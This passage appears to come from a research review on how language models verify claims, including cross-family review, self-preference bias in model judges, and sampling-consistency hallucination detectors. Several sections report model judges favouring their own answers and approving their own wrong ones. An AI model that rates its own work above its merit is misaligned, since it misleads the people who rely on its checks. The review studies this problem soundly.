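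These studies compare the references that models produce, but a reviewer has to judge references it is given. Two models may both accept an invented title even if only one of them would have produced it. The low overlap among invented references is therefore a reason to ask a second model for its own list of papers, but it's weaker evidence that the second model would reject a title the first one invented.

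### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

A wrong claim can also get past a reviewer because the model that wrote it makes convincing mistakes. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Reviewers caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions when stronger models had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

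The stronger model in that example comes from the reviewer's own family, so some of the drop could reflect shared errors. But nearly all the reviewers showed the pattern, including those from other families. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the kinds of mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make surface errors, which a reviewer can notice without solving the problem. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that omission, so the solution reads well.

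When no such slip is visible, the reviewer has to know the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that reviewers often write their own solution and compare it with the one under review. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms they examined included a mistake in the reviewer's own solution. Checking therefore depends on the same ability as answering, a problem VeriMap also found with images.

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to review answers to grade-school maths problems from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The reviewer and the models it reviewed therefore came from different families. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. The rate levelled off among the three largest models.

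A stronger reviewer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected some correct ones. On harder maths problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

*Hard2Verify* applies a similar comparison to stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to problems from recent competitions, so any errors were the models' own. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it was false, inadequately justified or built on an earlier mistake.

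All three models, acting as reviewers, caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at these problems. GPT-5 and Gemini both did worst on Gemini's errors, so a model isn't always worst at catching its own. Gemini's trouble with its own work could be own-error dependence, or it could equally be that Gemini's mistakes are hard for any reviewer to catch. VeriMap tries to separate these explanations by adjusting for how convincing each model's errors are, but Pandit and colleagues make no such adjustment.

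The benchmark also shows that strong reviewers can do much better than VeriMap's small ones. GPT-5's balanced accuracy on individual steps was 86.5%, while weaker models accepted almost everything and scored close to 50%. However, while a reviewer can work through a proof, longer reasoning can't supply a publication record that the model never learned.

### Does a second model help?

A reviewer from another model family avoids the problem of a model accepting its own errors, but it can still accept errors that both models make. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves or others in their family. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled those of the model under review, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained least from self-review and most from review by a model from another family.

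Lower correlation doesn't guarantee many fewer shared errors, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show with a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the false acceptance rates of two reviewers, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two reviewers accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 only lowers it to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each reviewer's false acceptance rate gives 4.2%. In this example, better reviewers help much more than slightly more independent ones.

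The correlations in the example come from an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues in which 15 open models judged true and false statements. The researchers read the verdicts with probes, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Written verdicts might behave differently, although overall their errors were about as correlated as the probes' errors.

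*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) compared pairs of written reviews. It reused the Korean texts from the Cross-Context Review experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was both author and reviewer, and added reviewers from OpenAI and Google. In the main comparison, every reviewer worked in a fresh context and saw only the text. An error counted as found if it appeared in either review in a pair.

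| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, all 30 texts | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, all 30 texts | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, 29 texts | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, 29 texts | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The last two rows leave out one text because a review session failed. The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews (p = 0.006, adjusted for multiple comparisons), but it didn't clearly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews (p = 0.184). The first result also comes from a favourable set of runs. Across combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

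Replacing a Claude review with one by GPT-5.4 changes both the reviewer's origin and its ability. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in its first run and Claude found 56, so GPT-5.4 may have improved the pair of reviews by being the better reviewer. The two models also found partly different errors. On average, two Claude runs shared 52% of the errors that either had found, while a Claude run and a GPT-5.4 run shared 46%. But overlap can also be lower because one reviewer finds more errors than the other.

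The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a useful contrast because it had a different origin from Claude but no greater ability. In single reviews of the text alone, its F1 was 27.0%, slightly below Claude's 28.6%. Separating the effects of origin and ability would require models of similar ability from different families, each reviewing its own errors and the others'.

Even the mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4, showed signs of shared weaknesses. Their first runs together found 56.7% of the errors, but would have found about 64% if the two models had missed errors independently.

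The test may still understate what an outside reviewer can add, because Claude itself planted the errors in separate sessions. It evidently knew enough to write each mistake on purpose, so the design excludes errors caused by gaps in its knowledge, which are the ones a model with different gaps would be most likely to catch.

An outside reviewer also has gaps in its knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the GPT and Gemini reviewers' 1,995 false findings to the reviewer's knowledge or lack of it, using a keyword search that nobody checked by hand. In 136 of these, the finding was that a feature or tool connected with Claude didn't exist. A reviewer could also label a real paper as fabricated if its training ended before the paper appeared.

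## Does a model favour its own writing when authorship is hidden?

A model might pass its own errors in a fresh context because it favours its own style of writing, as well as because of shared knowledge gaps. Self-preference bias is the tendency to favour one's own output over another's beyond what its quality justifies. Unlike self-attribution bias, it can appear when nothing in the prompt reveals the author, and it may be one cause of own-error dependence.

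In most tests, a model acts as a judge and compares several answers to the same question. Developers use such judges to rank models and guide training, so a judge that favours its own answers can distort both.

### Why a win rate can't measure the bias

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer, but even an unbiased judge should do this more often if its answers are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question with authorship hidden. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's in 99.4% of comparisons, which could partly reflect quality, since the eight judges together also ranked its answers far ahead of the rest. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, but still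 ranked its answers higher than the other judges did.

A better measure compares the judge's choices with the correct answers. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers. Each pair has one answer written by the judge and one by another model, and exactly one of the two is right.

| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer is right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Other answer is right | 12 | 18 | 30 |
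| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The judge's win rate by its own count is 75%, but it deserved 70%, so the excess is five points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this excess into two parts. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, u the share of the remaining pairs in which it picks its own answer anyway, and d the share of deserved wins that it recognises. Then

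excess = (1 − a)u − a(1 − d).

In this example, the excess is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 12 undeserved wins minus 7 overlooked ones. The two kinds of mistake can cancel out, so a judge with no excess may still pick many of its own wrong answers. Several studies therefore report u, which is 40% here, separately.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers use outside judges. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the win rate that three outside models give a judge from the win rate it gives itself. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% and the outside models gave it 54.5%, so Qwen did not favour itself by this measure. Comparing Qwen's figure only with the 50.0% that Llama gave it would have suggested that Qwen was slightly biased. The outside models are an imperfect standard, since they agreed with human annotators on only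 74 of 100 sampled pairs.

Ansari and colleagues also use outside judges, but they measure bias in ranks. If the other seven judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is one position. The average over the eight models was 1.22 positions, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 positions, so it depends little on being told who wrote what.

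Agreement among models doesn't establish medical accuracy, however, and the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete. A model that favours a certain treatment will recommend it in its own answer and then approve of it when judging. The 1.22 positions may therefore reflect agreement with the model's own opinions as much as a preference for its own writing.

### Self-recognition and familiarity

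The first detailed explanation was that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one of them the model's own. In separate prompts, they asked each model which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy.

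All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries. The researchers had no human ratings for each pair, but they could compare the models' preferences. If model A prefers its own summaries to model B's 60% of the time, and B prefers its own to A's 60% of the time, they can't both be judging quality correctly.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well the models recognised their own summaries. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it.

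Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that a judge can favour its own writing without recognising it. The judge may prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text to which it assigns high probability, and its own text usually has low perplexity.

The first test compared model judges' preferences with human votes on chatbot responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just listed some. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own response.

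The researchers then measured perplexity. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. This supports the familiarity explanation, but the researchers couldn't test it on GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

### When the model's own answer is wrong

A self-check matters most when the model's own answer is wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the analysis focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

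Strong models were mostly right when they preferred their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% in general knowledge. Both findings can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong when the other model is right. Stronger models also tended to pick their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did.

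This still doesn't show that the judge favours its own writing. In the 100-pair example, the judge got 30 questions wrong, so it may not know the right answers to them and might pick any model's wrong answer just as often. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the better rival answer. If the judge in the example picked its own wrong answer 12 times out of 30 and the substitute 11 times, being the author would add only about three percentage points.

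They applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen, Wei and colleagues. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. The following cases show how much the outcome varied:

| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answer | Excess over support for another model's worse answer |
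|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

These percentages are average vote probabilities, so they aren't comparable with the 86% above, which counts verdicts. *Beyond the Surface* had measured a bias of 41.7 points for the tiny model in the first row. That model's votes were close to random, and random votes give a weak answer more support than it deserves, no matter who wrote it. GPT-4 supported its own worse summaries less than other models' worse summaries, the opposite of what the recognition explanation predicts, although another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were worse.

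The two large models kept an excess of about 20 points on general knowledge, so the 89.6% average does not mean that every model is nearly unbiased. Qwen2.5-72B's excess in maths was similar, but it is based on only 20 wrong answers.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned before giving a verdict. With the control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently reduce the excess, and seemed to increase it for Qwen models. These results could both hold if reasoning helps a judge reject wrong answers from any author without making it less partial to its own.

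Own-error dependence may have a similar explanation, since a reviewer's own errors all fall on questions it got wrong.

### Do models recognise themselves or good writing?

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. They compared each model's accuracy at recognising its own text with its rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Models recognised their own text almost perfectly against much weaker models, but did worse than chance against much stronger ones because they identified the stronger model's text as their own.

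The models were apparently using quality as a clue to authorship. When they compared two texts, the one they picked as better was usually the one they picked as their own. This weakens the argument that recognition causes preference, because a judgement of quality could produce both.

Quality doesn't fully explain these results, though. In paired comparisons against models with equal ratings, 21 of 23 model configurations had an estimated accuracy above chance at recognising their own text. Training a model to recognise its own text can also make it prefer that text. After St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to do this, it ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on a set of general instructions. When they instead trained it to claim Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. But Llama-3.1-8B ranked its own answers lower after five of seven kinds of training.

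If a model prefers its own writing, rather than model-written text in general, it should choose that writing more often than other models do. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, using data from Laurito and colleagues (2025). Five models described products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between each description and a human-written one.

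For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three datasets, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). All five models shared a much stronger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones, choosing them in 77% to 95% of cases, while people chose them in 36%.

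The data can't rule out a premium below about four points, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin, who owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, discloses a business interest in the question.

The same calculation gave a premium of 14.8 points in an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one model-written passage. Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage in that experiment restates information already in the model. The product descriptions didn't have this problem, because the human and model versions used the same facts.

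### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the format. When a judge sees two texts side by side, it can compare their styles, and even a slight preference can decide the outcome. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compared formats on the same instruction-following task and found much stronger bias in paired choices than when the judge rated one text or gave yes-or-no verdicts on specific criteria. In St. Amand and colleagues' tests, models were also worse at recognising their own writing when they saw a single text, and were often close to chance.

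The task matters too, because judging an open-ended answer leaves room for taste, while a program can check whether an answer uses only capital letters. Guey and Bougault used criteria that a program can check and found no sign that writers resisted edits to their own drafts. Writers rejected a verified fix in 39 cases, and in 38 of them the stated reason was a flaw in the edit rather than a preference for the original. However, a model can still favour its own writing when the criteria are checkable, as the remaining excess on general-knowledge questions shows.

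Finally, the studies account for differences in quality in different ways. A raw win rate includes real differences in quality. Using outside judges removes some of these differences, and substituting another wrong answer also accounts for questions the judge can't answer. Żatuchin's review of other work shows that much can remain unclear even when the texts are of equal quality. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, eight of 20 judges favoured their own text and nine favoured the other model's.

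Żatuchin's *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though none scored its own answers. Shared style or shared beliefs could explain this without self-recognition.

### A verdict on a single claim

The yes-or-no verdicts in Pombal and colleagues' study are the closest match to a true-or-false check, because neither involves comparing one text with another. Twelve models judged whether answers met criteria that a program could verify. The researchers divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own outputs by its rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

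On instruction-following, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. The higher of those two was 1.30, for Qwen3-235B. At that ratio, a model that passed 50% of other models' false claims would pass 65% of its own.

The ratios varied more for code, where judges had to decide whether a program would pass particular tests. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and Qwen3-235B's was 0.8. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so its high ratio probably reflects a very low false acceptance rate on other models' code. For instance, rates of 20% on its own code and 1% on other models' code would give a ratio of 20.

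Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were just harder to judge. They sorted the code into four groups by how accurately all twelve models had judged it, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of them. This check doesn't rule out that GPT-5 misunderstood the problems it failed and then judged its code with the same misunderstanding.

When a model checks an isolated factual claim, its preference for its own style is probably a smaller problem than a mistake shared by writer and checker. A title or date has little style to recognise, and Pombal and colleagues found only a weak link between self-preference and perplexity. In a self-check, all the claims also come from the same model, so, as with the SWE-bench patches, favouring them makes true and false claims harder to tell apart only if the false ones benefit more. This is an inference from experiments on longer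 texts, none of which tested isolated factual claims.

### Does hiding the style help?

Rewording an answer can reduce self-preference, but it can't remove a belief the judge shares with the author. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested five models on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The same changes had less effect when neither answer was the judge's own, so damage to the answer's quality doesn't fully explain the result.

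The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. Once the answers no longer differed in style, the judge apparently chose the one it agreed with.

Rewriting worked better in *Beyond the Surface*, where an outside model put both answers into the same lively style. Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The tasks were open-ended, so style probably mattered more than in questions with one right answer.

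Restating a prose claim as a plain, self-contained sentence is an easy precaution, and a fresh-context check often does this anyway. It doesn't work for a title, because replacing even two words of "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" with synonyms produces a different title. The same change to a real title would usually produce one that doesn't exist.

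## What does agreement among repeated answers show?

Sampling consistency has the model generate each answer in its own fresh context. Unlike most fresh-context checks, it doesn't show the model the claim or ask it to judge an answer.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to illustrate why a model's repeated answers agree on facts it has learned but vary when the answers are made up. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer", so repeated samples agree. After "John Smith is a", it may spread its probability over many occupations, so the samples can differ.

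### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT tests a passage sentence by sentence.

1. The model writes the passage at temperature zero.
2. It writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. A language model receives one sentence from the original and one of the new passages, and says whether the passage supports the sentence.
4. Each "yes" counts as 0, each "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the 20 passages.

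If five passages support a sentence and 15 don't, its score is 0.75, which suggests that the sentence was made up. The third step shows a model the claim, but the model only has to compare two texts and doesn't need to know whether the claim is true. The researchers also tried four other ways of making the comparison, including a small classifier that recognises contradictions and a simple search for words that rarely appear in the other passages.

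The SelfCheckGPT test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all detection rates. Random guessing would score 73.0%, the share of sentences that were inaccurate. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%, compared with at most 87.5% for methods based on GPT-3's word probabilities.

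Many of the passages were almost entirely invented, which made the task easier. When Manakul and colleagues excluded passages that were invented throughout and looked only for entirely false sentences, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2% and guessing scored 29.7%. Comparing each sentence with the real Wikipedia paragraph instead of the 20 samples raised the score to 65.3%.

### Semantic entropy

Short answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy method groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

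1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. A second model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, compares the answers. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. With p as each cluster's share of the probability, the semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p.

The standard version calculates p from the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each cluster. If the user can't see those probabilities, a discrete version can use the share of answers in each cluster instead, and it performs about as well.

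Suppose someone asks ten times who wrote a certain paper, and the answers form clusters of 8, 1 and 1. The discrete version gives

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Clusters of 8, 1 and 1 | 0.64 |
| Clusters of 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| All different | 2.30 |

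Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero even if all of them are wrong. Entropy also describes the set of answers to a question as a whole. If the answers form clusters of 8, 1 and 1, the entropy is 0.64 whether the claim being checked came up eight times or once, so anyone checking a specific claim should also look at which cluster it falls in.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the clustering step, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations.

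Biographies need an extra step, because one sample may describe a person's family and the next their career. SelfCheckGPT can therefore flag a true sentence if the other samples leave that fact out. Farquhar and colleagues instead split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, so that the answers to each question were about the same fact.

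### Errors that come back the same

Sampling consistency can't detect errors that a model repeats as reliably as facts, such as learned misconceptions, so its usefulness depends on how common such errors are.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy and a true answer can at best tie with it. P(True), which shows the model the answer and asks whether it is true, did somewhat better on these errors, at 0.53 to 0.75.

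Since AUROC is an average over pairs of true and false answers, the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds of error. With rounded values of 0.90 and 0.45, and s as the share of errors that are self-consistent,

overall AUROC = 0.90(1 − s) + 0.45s.

If a quarter of the errors are self-consistent, this gives 0.79, about the average that Farquhar and colleagues found. It gives 0.68 if half of them are and 0.56 if three quarters are.

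That share may well rise as models improve. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy could therefore become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones even as total errors fall.

A model can repeat an error without having learned it as a belief. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model said three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball. The model may have known nothing about Noto. Baseball is popular in Japan, so a Japanese name could be enough to make it the most probable guess. When asked who composed "The Mission", a model gave three different wrong answers: "various", James Horner and The Doors. The right answer was Ennio Morricone.

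Darshan and colleagues tested four small models and counted an error as repeated if at least two of three answers agreed. Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of all errors, depending on the model and dataset. Whether an error repeated depended on the model as well as the question. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, both got 347 questions wrong. Of these, 181 produced repeated errors in LLaDA and varying ones in Dream, while only 17 produced repeated errors in Dream and varying ones in LLaDA.

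Repeated answers can agree because the question suggests the answer. A model asked which field "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" belongs to could answer "computer security" every time without having seen any such paper. Asking who wrote it is a better test because the title doesn't suggest any names. Farquhar and colleagues propose extending their method by rephrasing the question. This might expose a guess that depends on one wording, but probably not a learned misconception.

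### Have answers become too uniform?

Training assistants to give answers people prefer can make their answers less varied. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The version of Qwen3-14B without assistant training gave a single cluster on 1.0% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the trained version.

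The figure was only 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, so it seems to depend on how the developer trained the model. The method should also produce a single cluster when the answer is right. TruthfulQA is an unfavourable test because its questions invite common misconceptions, which sampling consistency can't be expected to catch.

Newer commercial models also did poorly in a test reported in *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled ten answers per question and calculated the AUROC of semantic entropy. They compared this with a graded measure, which accounts for how similar the answers are without sorting them into clusters.

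| Task | GPT-5.1, clusters | GPT-5.4, clusters | GPT-5.4, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions, from memory | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous general questions (AmbigQA) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

On most of these tasks, semantic entropy was little better than guessing. When the model was wrong, all its answers fell into one cluster in 39% of cases on AmbigQA and in 99% on the financial summaries.

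Part of this uniformity probably comes from the clustering. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merged answers with similar embeddings. In one of their examples, the right answer was "December 15, 2022" and the model gave the year as 2021. Two such dates have very similar embeddings, so answers with different years could end up in the same cluster. The graded measure raised GPT-5.4's AUROC on the summaries from 0.49 to 0.72, so the model's answers differed in ways the clusters had hidden. The graded measure made no difference for GPT-5.1 on the same task.

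The models' token probabilities also contained information that the clusters lacked. On the finance and law questions, a score based on these probabilities reached 0.77 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.52 for semantic entropy. This method works only if the developer lets users see the probabilities.

Agreement worked better for reasoning models in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models on 17 tasks. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice, where a program can compare answers exactly. The score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The last column averages this score with the models' stated confidence.

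| Subject | 2 answers | 5 answers | 8 answers | 2 answers and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Science and engineering | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

In all three subjects, two answers with stated confidence beat eight answers without it. For one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, agreement was a weaker signal after long reasoning than after short reasoning. Del and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may consider and discard several solutions within one attempt, so some of its uncertainty would never show up as a difference between final answers.

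So some models' answers to some questions have become too uniform, but this is not true in general. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes training models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain. Its training examples include, for each question, several answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently, so the method can help only if training on varied wording also makes the content of answers more varied.

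### Clusters, temperature and number of samples

Clustering can also separate answers that should count as the same. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The clustering model put these in different clusters, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. The choice of clustering method can change the results a lot. In Liu's study, comparing word pairs put all the answers in a single cluster for 40% of questions, and comparing embeddings did so for 79%. For references, a good clustering rule would separate different years but ignore differences in punctuation.

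The method needs a temperature above zero, but raising it further has limited value. In Liu's study, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 40% at 1.0, but only to 38% at 1.5. More variation also doesn't necessarily improve detection. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers on both semantic entropy and token probabilities, and between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.2 their average AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA but rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA. A user would have to find the best temperature by trying the method on questions with known answers.

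Extra samples help most with guesses that are fairly stable but not fixed. If a model gives the same invented answer with probability p each time, the chance that n samples all give it is pⁿ. With p = 0.8, three samples all agree 51% of the time and ten samples 11%. With p = 0.99, ten samples all agree 90% of the time. Both SelfCheckGPT and the reasoning models improved less with each additional sample.

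### Questions with several right answers

Answers can also vary because more than one is correct. One AmbigQA question, for example, asks how many people sit on a criminal jury. Jury sizes differ between jurisdictions, so 6, 7, 12 and 15 all count as correct. A model could give a different correct number each time, and its answers would then have high entropy. Naming the jurisdiction in the question would remove this source of variation.

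Despite such false alarms, semantic entropy did better on AmbigQA than on any other dataset for GPT-5.1 in Pawar and colleagues' test. The problem is more serious for a request such as "name an important paper on seismic design", which has hundreds of right answers, because a model could name a different real paper each time.

### Repetition and consensus as filters for references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the 2026 audit that compared the titles cited by different models, also tested whether repetition identifies real references. Ten models listed papers on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and each model received every prompt three times. A program then searched three scholarly databases for the resulting 69,557 citations.

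The repetition filter keeps a reference if the same model gives it in at least two of the three runs. Of the references it kept, 88.9% matched a real publication, but so did 28.6% of those it discarded because they appeared only once.

The consensus filter keeps a title only if at least a set number of models cite it. It discards titles cited by only one model, few of which were real. A threshold of three also discards titles cited by exactly two models, 87.4% of which were real. Someone who can look up the remaining doubtful titles might therefore prefer a threshold of two. The 87.4% is a share of the discarded two-model titles, not of all real titles, so it isn't a false alarm rate.

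The scoring probably makes both filters look better than they are. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* counts a reference as real only if its title, authors and year closely match a database record. Of the references it rejected, 58.3% fell just below the threshold, and only 6.0% had no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication. A model with web search checked 75 references from just below the threshold and found that 71 were genuine. A small error in a title also makes it less likely to match the title from another run or model, so the same error can make a real paper look both unrepeated and fabricated.

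The filters probably favour famous papers too. The models had to list at least eight important or recent papers, so a real but less prominent one could easily appear in only one run. The models already tended to cite well-known work. Their median verified reference had about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the four fields. The audit also left out the largest models and reasoning models, so its percentages may not apply to them.

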